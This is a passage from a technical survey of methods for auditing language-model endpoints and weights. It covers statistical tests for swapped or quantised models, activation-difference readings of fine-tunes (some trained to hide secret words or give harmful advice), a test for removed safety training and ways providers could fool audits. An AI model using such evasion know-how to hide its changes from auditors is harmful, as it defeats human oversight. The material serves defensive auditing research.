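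The test also uses the reference model to score each response. At every position, the model ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that appears. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0. The endpoint's percentile is the fraction of the 100 reference scores that its score exceeds, so a score higher than 83 of them has a percentile of 0.83. If the models are identical, every percentile is equally likely, and the percentiles from 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the models differ, the percentiles are usually too concentrated in some part of that range.

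The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where r₁ to rₙ are the percentiles in ascending order. With four prompts, perfectly even percentiles would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends a fraction of requests to an altered model. The table shows each test's power, averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1.

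| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests used a 5% significance level, so a test that couldn't tell the models apart would score about 0.05. Neither test could detect the 8-bit version of Gemma. A hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model was much easier to detect because it changes nearly every answer. The MMD test used only 100 responses, to match the rank-based test. Gao and colleagues used more than twice as many in their experiments.

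The rank-based test is less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. On Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B, the MMD test reported a difference in every trial and the rank-based test in 19% of trials. The endpoint was dropping the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

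### Monitoring one endpoint over time

The rank-based test needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a closed model, but an auditor can still compare an endpoint with its own past outputs. To do this, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token of output and store the logprobs returned with it. To compare two periods, they average each token's logprob within each period, then take the mean absolute difference over all tokens. If the averages for two tokens move from −0.5 and −1.2 to −0.6 and −1.0, the result is 0.15. They use a permutation test to get a p-value for this difference. When a token is missing from one of the returned lists, they give it the lowest logprob in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

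On 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, logprob tracking had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a test that tracks accuracy on 100 algebra questions. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of one weight in every 1,024. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

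Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with their method would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Both figures are for one response per prompt per hour. Each test in the benchmark compared two sets of ten responses per prompt, so collecting ten new responses per prompt every hour would cost about ten times as much with either method.

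On the 189 live endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They set a strict threshold because they had no way to check the results. Of the four providers they contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* is nearly as sensitive but needs only text. It uses prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the higher logit, so even a slight change to the model breaks the tie. Raising one of two equal logits by 0.05 increases that token's share from 50% to only 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature 0.01.

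To find prompts where the model's top tokens are tied, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that return different tokens. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small variations in how servers process requests make them common. At least one such prompt was found on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five of these prompts and three responses to each, the test had an AUROC of 0.90, and running it every hour cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing had an AUROC of 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

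In 23 days of live use, this method also found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. After such a change, the auditor has to look for new prompts, because a prompt that produces a tie in one model seldom produces one in another.

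Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this search by using the same prompts for every model. Their system, Stability Monitor, collects 800 responses of a few tokens each and converts them to embeddings. For each prompt, it then computes the energy distance between the new embeddings x and the baseline embeddings y:

energy distance = 2 · mean |x − y| − mean |x − x′| − mean |y − y′|

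This has the same structure as MMD, with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. Stability Monitor sums the results for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It repeats the test every few hours and combines the p-values, so that many weak signs of a change can together trigger an alarm.

In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantisation in the first batch of responses after each change. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 batches to trigger an alarm. Zhu and colleagues failed to detect 8-bit quantisation, but the results don't conflict, since Stability Monitor used eight times as many requests and a different model. On live endpoints for the open model Kimi K2, it found no changes at the developer's own endpoint in November 2025, but almost every batch from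 another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm. A change of model at such an unstable endpoint would be hard to distinguish from its usual variation.

### Choosing a test

The table compares the tests in the configurations described above.

| Test | Reads from the endpoint | Reference | Requests per test | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Open weights or earlier responses | 250 | 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit |
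| Rank-based test | Text | Open weights | 100 | Closed models, most 8-bit quantisation |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | Earlier responses | 10 | LoRA, endpoints without logprobs |
| Tied prompts | First token | Earlier responses | 15 | Endpoints without ties or with hidden reasoning |
| Stability Monitor | A few tokens | Earlier responses | 800 | Slow to notice small changes in temperature |

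A test that uses earlier responses as its reference can't show whether the endpoint ever served the right model. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model from the first day will pass every time. Tests that use only one token also miss changes that appear later in a response, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times.

Providers can also change the access and prices that an auditor relies on. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there. A dishonest provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use everyday prompts, which are harder to spot, but they did not try their test against a provider that knew how it worked.

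A willing provider can offer a cryptographic proof instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system in which the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal on the model's weights, and can then prove that those weights generated a particular reply. For Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. The technology has advanced a lot since 2024, when Gao and colleagues described a proof that took 41 minutes for a small image classifier.

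Producing the proofs still takes about 72 times the computation of ordinary serving. Proving every reply would be impractical for most providers, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to their computation. That could deter providers from substituting another model if they could not predict which replies customers would ask them to prove.

### Naming the model

If an endpoint fails the test, the auditor has to compare it with many known models to find out which one it serves instead. Gao and colleagues' distances give a rough indication, since models from the same family tended to be closer to each other than models of the same size. Bruckner used much shorter responses, the one-word answers to trivial requests, and measured the distance between models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Ying and colleagues used between layers. Bruckner computed it in bits, so its maximum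 is 1.

Suppose two models simulate a coin flip. One answers heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, so their distributions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the average of the two is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of the first model from this average is

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

The other model's divergence from the average is the same by symmetry, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also 0.278 bits.

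Bruckner put 10 such requests to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, for $34 in total. Some answers were distinctive. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often returned 47 and Llama 3.3 most often returned 53. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all 40 combinations of request and language. The median distance was 0.463 between different models and 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, which differ only because the samples are small.

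The equal error rate of 7.3% applies to checking a claimed identity. Naming an unknown model is harder, because an auditor who compared one endpoint with all 165 models at that threshold would also accept about 12 wrong ones. The rate is also an average over all pairs of models, most of them unrelated, whereas a provider trying to save money might well substitute a smaller model from the same family.

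Bruckner also tested whether a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family. It did for 59.5% of models, whereas always guessing Qwen, the largest family, would be right for 18.4%. The 59.5% figure is lowered by 17 unrelated models that share the label "other". Without them, accuracy is about 66%. Accuracy by family ranges from 90% for GPT to 55% for Gemini.

The fingerprints can point to undisclosed relationships between models, but they don't prove them. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an open Qwen3 model, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers. Further training can also obscure a model's origins. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's fingerprint is closer to those of Qwen's models than to that of any Llama model.

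Differences between providers add to the uncertainty. The median distance between two providers' versions of the same model was 0.227. When Bruckner checked identities against a reference from another provider, AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result by saying these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, since 95% of pairs of different models were further apart than that cut-off.

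Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, because their one-word answers depend on the reasoning as well as the prompt. This excluded OpenAI's o-series and some other companies' flagship chat models. An auditor could analyse longer answers from these models, as READER does, and an operator could also compare their layer entropies, which differ between some model families.

### Changes that affect behaviour

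All of these tests can flag a change that no user would notice. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Different hardware can round calculations slightly differently, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, even if the weights stay the same.

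But some server changes are harmful. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified the problem, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor therefore needs a way to tell whether a change matters.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a test, called behavioural shift auditing. It scores every response from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and compares the two endpoints' distributions of scores instead of their text. It is designed to raise an alarm only if the distributions differ by more than a chosen tolerance, ε.

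The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores have changed. For each prompt, the test multiplies the gambler's money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b is the old model's score, b′ is the new model's score, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how best to bet. If the scores have not changed by more than the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. An alarm at 20 units therefore limits false alarms to 5% over the whole audit, however often the auditor looks at the result.

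Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.1 for every prompt. With no tolerance, the gambler's money passes 20 units after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, this takes 67 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, the money slowly shrinks and the test never raises an alarm.

Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved 10 versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered version in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

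The tolerance has to match a difference the auditor would accept. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it to how much toxicity scores differed when they changed the same model's sampling settings. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, and the test detected all five versions. One of them, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse less. The test detected changes less often as they raised the tolerance towards the actual size of each change.

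In another experiment, they scored translations and set the tolerance to the difference made by adding examples to the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model, set off the alarm in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. Aya's translations were much better, averaging 0.297 against Llama 3's 0.168. An alarm therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse, so the auditor has to check the direction of the change separately.

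A hardware switch like Parasail's would probably not trigger a toxicity test with a sensible tolerance, though nobody has run both kinds of test on the same endpoint during such a switch. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running a cheap test often and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. That investigation could include a behavioural test.

A behavioural test can miss a harmful change if it scores the wrong behaviour or uses the wrong prompts. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) reports that several quantised open models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions, but 24% to 27% of their answers to open questions contained stereotypes, which an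 auditor who scored only refusals would have missed. The share was similar at all levels of compression, so it is unclear whether quantisation was the cause.

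## Recognising retrained versions of a model from their activations

Tests that compare endpoints can show that a model has changed, but they reveal little about how. Someone with the weights of both the altered model and the original can learn more by running both on the same fixed text and subtracting one model's hidden states from the other's. Because the text is identical, the difference comes from whatever training separates the two models. This requires only forward passes, and the altered model doesn't have to generate any text. Without the original, they can compare the altered model's hidden states on two kinds of fixed input, such as harmful and harmless requests.

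### Grouping models by their training data

Fine-tuning can affect a model's response even when the prompt has no content. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) gave fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B a template with the task left blank, in effect asking only for a response. Most answers were generic, but the version trained on code sometimes began a program to test for prime numbers. The researchers expected the hidden states behind the answers to carry a more consistent signal of the fine-tuning.

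Their method uses five such empty prompts. For each prompt x, it takes the hidden state h of the last token after the final layer, and averages the differences between the two models:

v = (1/5) Σᵢ [h_tuned(xᵢ) − h_original(xᵢ)]

For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector v has 4,096 numbers. Two fine-tuned models have similar vectors if training moved them away from the original model in a similar direction.

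Xu and colleagues made 15 fine-tuned versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three versions specialised in each of five domains (law, maths, medicine, common sense and coding), and each learned from 3,000 examples that no other version saw. The silhouette score measures how well the vectors group by domain:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance to the other models in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and a negative score means models lie closer to another group than to their own.

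| What represents each model | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|
| All changes to the weights | −0.04 |
| Sentence embeddings of its answers | 0.09 |
| Positions of the largest weight changes | 0.19 |
| Difference in logits | 0.51 |
| Difference in hidden states | 0.61 |

The answers alone barely separate the domains, whereas the logits preserve most of the grouping. Hidden states add another 0.10.

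Each domain in this experiment was a single dataset, so the three medical models all learned from questions of the same kind and format. The score therefore shows that the vectors can identify models trained on the same dataset, which is easier than recognising medicine as a subject. On five parts of a general instruction collection, whose subjects overlap more, the score fell to 0.41. It was highest, at 0.93, for nine models given preference training on three different datasets.

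The score also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Varying the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 within each group left the score at 0.62, but varying the learning rate cut it to 0.38 on average and to 0.23 for Qwen. Models that strangers upload will differ in learning rate, so these lower figures are probably a better estimate of how well the method would work in practice.

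The empty prompts worked better than prompts about particular domains. The domain prompts scored only 0.42, perhaps because they push every model towards the same subject and hide what is specific to each.

Grouping models doesn't reveal what the models in a group have in common. To find out, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the original model on just 20 examples from a domain and looked for the group closest to that copy. They found the right group in 13 of 15 cases. An auditor could do the same for each domain they suspect, which would require some training, but not of the model under test.

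### Reading the subject of a fine-tune

The Activation Difference Lens translates the difference between two models into words. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a fine-tuned model and its original. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens. The averages often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

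One way to read an average is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, then see which tokens the model predicts. For a version of Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts about baking, the top predictions included "culinary" and "masterful". The other way is to steer the model along the average, as Martorell and Bianchi did with their probes, while it answers an unrelated request. Minder and colleagues tried this on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had come to favour cats, although its training data consisted only of number sequences. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model offered a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

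The tests covered 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. For each fine-tune, an agent built on GPT-5 received the readings and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. In some runs it could also question both models. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

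| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The readings more than doubled the share of fine-tunes whose broad subject the agent identified, even though it asked a tenth as many questions. Much of the success of the agents without readings came from the guessing-game models, because their responses openly mention the game.

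The comparison does not require the fine-tuned model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues repeated it with base models from before chat training, so the difference reflected both chat training and the later fine-tuning. The agent's grades hardly changed in tests with five sets of false facts and two models.

A newer method, from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), describes the difference between two models in plain language. It uses networks that other researchers had trained to describe a model's hidden states, but gives them the difference between two models' hidden states. The method was tested on 20 fine-tunes of each of four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each fine-tune concealed a secret word, and the descriptions named the word for most of them. The most informative tokens were in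 the fixed text that opens every conversation, before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not need to generate any text. On models trained to give harmful advice, the method did better than an approach based on text alone but worse than the best existing methods.

### Screening without generating output

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the purpose. A platform that hosts users' models therefore can't prompt a suspicious one to check whether it produces this material.

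Their method, Gaussian probing, looks only at hidden states. They developed it for image models, not language models, and specifically for adaptors, sets of LoRA matrices that users share as separate files. The image models start from random noise and remove it in steps. Gaussian probing attaches an adaptor to its base model, feeds in noise without a prompt, and averages the hidden states H at chosen layers:

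Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

where ν₁ to νₘ are the noise samples and T is the number of steps. The procedure never turns the result into an image. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors of known type, then sorts new adaptors by their averages.

Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on legal adult pornography. Gaussian probing separated the two kinds well, even when the test adaptors had been trained on datasets the classifier had not seen. In two of the three image models, Gaussian probing could hardly distinguish two datasets of the same kind, so it appears to respond mainly to content. Classifiers that read the adaptors' weights could often distinguish such datasets, which suggests that they also relied on incidental traces of how the adaptors were made.

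The main test used adaptors specialised for abuse material. The team accessed these adaptors through authorised organisations and did not handle the underlying images. There were 18, 34 and 74 such adaptors for the three image models, and Gaussian probing recognised all of them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adaptors for two of the models and 4.2% for the third.

These samples are small, and a result of 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 81%. The ordinary adaptors came from CivitAI, a public sharing platform, so the classifier may also have picked up differences between the sources. Even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work, because CivitAI's users train hundreds of thousands of adaptors in a month. A platform could use the method to decide which uploads to investigate first, but an alarm would be weak grounds for accusing a user.

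### A test for altered safety training

An auditor can usually test how a language model handles harmful requests by sending some and counting refusals. But this takes time, and it can miss harmful requests that the auditor did not think of. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a faster test from Google that uses only activations. The test is based on the assumption that safety training moves the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests apart, and that removing this training brings them back together.

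The test uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, in whichever layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth separates the two sets best. It then draws a line from the average harmless state to the average harmful one and measures where each prompt falls along that line:

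separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation

If the harmful prompts average 7 and the harmless ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2. Two further sets of pairs cover injected instructions and requests that call for a refusal. A full scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on one GPU.

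Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and sent each one 20 harmful requests. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Separation | 95% confidence interval | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat model | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, altered | 4.54 | 2.53 to 6.61 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat model | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 | 57% |
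| Llama 3.1 8B, altered version A | 1.38 | 0.46 to 2.39 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered version B | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered version C | 5.45 | 2.36 to 6.08 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B, chat model | 1.39 | 0.95 to 2.74 | 95% |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546 (p = 0.043), so models with more separation tended to comply less. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.83 to −0.02. The rank correlation was weaker (−0.423) and not significant.

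A low score is much more informative than a high one. The six models that scored below 3.5 complied with 75% to 95% of the harmful requests, while the eight that scored above it complied with 5% to 100%. An auditor would have good reason to distrust a model with a low score, but could not conclude from a high score that a model is safe.

Messenger had chosen the thresholds using the same 14 models, which makes them look more accurate than they are. To correct for this, Messenger recalculated the thresholds 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. This gave the expected result for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. Half of the models were ordinary chat models that were expected to pass, so passing every model would have scored 50%. In two of the four errors, the label was arguably wrong. Mistral 7B, for instance, was expected to pass because it is an ordinary chat model,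 but it complied with nearly every harmful request.

The scores are imprecise. Across all models and all three sets of prompts, the median confidence interval was 3.4 wide, and 62% of the intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. Four of the six chat models that passed on harmful content had intervals that extended below the pass mark. Three of the 14 scores on harmful content fell outside their intervals, one above and two below, so the intervals are only a rough guide. Using more than 16 pairs of prompts, and choosing the line and the layer on different pairs from those used for scoring, should help with both problems.

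A second check compares the model with its original. A model fails if its separation differs from the original's by more than 20%, or if the cosine similarity between the direction of its line and the original's is below 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Messenger reports that the altered Gemma fails this check. But at the layer the test selected, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation differed by about 15%, so the model would have passed under the stated rule. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at some other layers. Version C of Llama passes both checks, and Messenger concludes that an auditor has to test behaviour as well.

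### From narrow to ordinary retraining

The main objection to the results on fine-tuned models is that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions in training by shifting its hidden states towards baking on any text. Minder and colleagues found evidence for this by taking the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden states that lay along the difference between the two models and replacing it with the original model's values. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and better on ordinary text in two of them, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

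They then mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. A faint trace therefore doesn't mean the fine-tuning had little effect.

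Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and formats, left no clear trace in a comparison of three chat models with their base models. Adapting three models to interpret medical, food or satellite images left weak traces, but an agent that saw only the readings still described the training better than one that could ask the model 50 questions.

Comparing logits may work better than reading activations when the fine-tuning signal is diluted. In *Diff Mining*, logit comparison found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Both methods depend on a trace in ordinary text, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that they fail on hidden behaviours that leave no such trace.

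A provider's routine update usually draws on many kinds of data, so it probably resembles chat training more than training on a single subject such as baking. Comparing activations should still show that the model has changed, but is unlikely to show what the new data was about. Mixing even two subjects can obscure one of them. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on both maths and coding, its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with that of a model trained only on maths, but 0.27 with that of a model trained only on coding.

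Heavy retraining also makes a model's origin harder to identify. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the tokens that a model's late hidden states favour on 250 fixed questions. The test cases included five models that DeepSeek made by training existing models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The true original was always among the two closest candidates, but it ranked first for only one of the five models (average rank 1.8).

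Models trained separately on the same data can look as if they share an origin. In *TokenPrint*, such models had more similar fingerprints (0.48) than models fine-tuned from the same original (0.39). *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that, once models had received further training, several earlier fingerprints mostly tracked how similar the training texts were. An auditor who finds a close match therefore has to consider whether two developers simply used the same data.

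Seeing a model's activations as well as its outputs may help little in determining its origin. *TokenPrint* distinguished related from unrelated models with an AUROC of 0.72 a quarter of the way through the network and 0.90 at the output. It still reached 0.87 with only the top five output tokens, which some providers return to any customer.

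## Telling roles, personas and a model's own text apart

A model's signals can also change while its weights stay the same. The system prompt "You are a pirate" changes both a model's output and its hidden states, as does putting another author's text in place of the model's own answer. To recognise such changes, an observer has to know how one model's signals vary with context.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token distributions on text of known origin. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages, equivalent to 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens. In the abstract, they report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own (on-policy) text, across model families and sizes.

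The two medians alone aren't enough to tell how much authorship matters, because the chat answers also differ from the web pages in subject and style, and they come with a chat template, the fixed markers that show whose turn it is.

### Separating author, format and persona

To isolate these influences, G. and Lindsey had Llama and four other chat models (27 to 72 billion parameters) answer 20 simple questions, such as what causes thunder. Llama then read each answer as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text, without generating any text of its own.

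| Comparison | What changes | Where entropy is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models each talk to a small Qwen model that acts as the user | Turn and author | The chat model's turns |
| Llama reads answers by all five models | Author | Its own answers, in all three formats |
| Llama reads the same answers in three formats | Format | The assistant's turn |
| Llama's base model reads the same answers | Training of the reader | Little difference between authors |
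| All five models read one another's answers | Author and reader | Each reader's own answers |
| The same, with every model prompted to be a pirate or a scientist | Author and reader | Each reader's own answers |
| Llama writes and reads under eight personas | Persona | Matching personas, especially the default for both |

Two results suggest that Llama's answers are not simply easier to predict than the others. The base model was given the same answers, and Llama's were no easier for it to predict. Each of the other four models also had lower entropy on its own answers than on Llama's.

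Format has a separate effect, since moving identical words into the assistant's turn lowers the entropy further. *The Price of Format* (2025) also found that chat templates make the output of chat models less varied. The conversations in the first row can't separate the effects of author and format, because the user's turns differ from the assistant's in both.

Adopting a persona doesn't remove the effect of authorship on entropy either. When all five models played pirates, each still had the lowest entropy on its own pirate text. When Llama read its own text, entropy rose if the reading persona differed from the writing one. Entropy was also slightly higher when the same non-default persona did both than when the default persona did.

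These results are all average entropies, and G. and Lindsey do not report how often the entropy of a single answer would correctly identify its author. An observer would also need a baseline for the same format and kind of text, because format and kind of text can each shift entropy as much as authorship does.

### Model size and training

The gap between a model's own text and other models' text grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The factor of three to four in the abstract therefore probably reflects format and kind of text as well as authorship, at least for small models.

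OLMo 3 32B has public checkpoints from several stages of training, so G. and Lindsey could see when in training the gap appeared. They gave each checkpoint its own answers and those of the five other models as input.

| Stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Almost no gap | Almost no gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
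| After preference training | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Gap slightly wider | Gap wider, with the largest increase |

The gap appeared before the model had trained on its own output; supervised fine-tuning and preference training both used text from other sources. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns may make a model more confident on those turns, which would make its own tokens less surprising and lower its entropy further. This training history comes from one model.

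### How surprising tokens change entropy

To test how much a single token matters, G. and Lindsey took a context in which the next-token distribution had entropy H, added one token with surprisal S, and measured the entropy H′ of the following distribution. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to quite unlikely ones. The relative change was roughly linear:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

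The term (S − H)/H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope a gives the effect of that extra surprise, and β is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. For example, with invented values of H = 1 nat, a = 0.2 and β = 0, a token with a surprisal of 1 leaves the entropy at 1, and one with a surprisal of 3 raises it to 1.4. If β is −0.3 instead, the entropy becomes 0.7 and 1.1 respectively.

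The slope was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text, but β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat. G. and Lindsey took the chat measurements where an answer begins, so the drop in β may be smaller later in the answer.

This mechanism explains part of the gap between authors, because another author's tokens usually have higher surprisal than the model's predictions imply, which raises entropy. Sampling temperature also affects entropy. Even the base model's entropy fell as it generated text at low temperatures, stayed about level at temperature 1 and rose at high temperatures.

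The hidden states contain information about both surprisal and entropy, but only steering by surprisal substantially changed the model's output entropy. G. and Lindsey grouped tokens by surprisal, averaged the hidden states in each group, and steered the model towards these averages. Steering towards high surprisal raised the output entropy, and steering towards low surprisal lowered it. When they repeated this for entropy, steering across almost the whole range, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. A probe could therefore measure the model's uncertainty using a direction that has almost no effect on that uncertainty.

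The hidden states may also distinguish a model's own text more directly. When G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with turns written by another model, the directions that tracked entropy and surprise became almost perpendicular to those for the model's own turns, even though the same model read both versions in the same format. An operator might build a detector from this difference, but the study did not test one.

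Text that a model wrote is also not always on-policy, and it can raise the model's entropy if it appears where the model would have written something else. Llama usually settles on a topic before it writes its first word. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it chose the same food far more often than its base model did. G. and Lindsey then started its answer to this request with "Haggis is", an opening Llama had written when asked to describe haggis. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same opening followed the request about haggis. The same thing happened in all eight subjects they tried, but the effect reversed in the base model.

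### The problem of memorised text

If predictable tokens lower entropy, text the model has memorised should look like text it wrote. G. and Lindsey raise this problem but did not test memorised text. In a companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) confirms that Llama 3.1 70B has very low entropy on passages from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. A detector that treated low entropy as a sign of the model's own text would attribute these passages to Llama.

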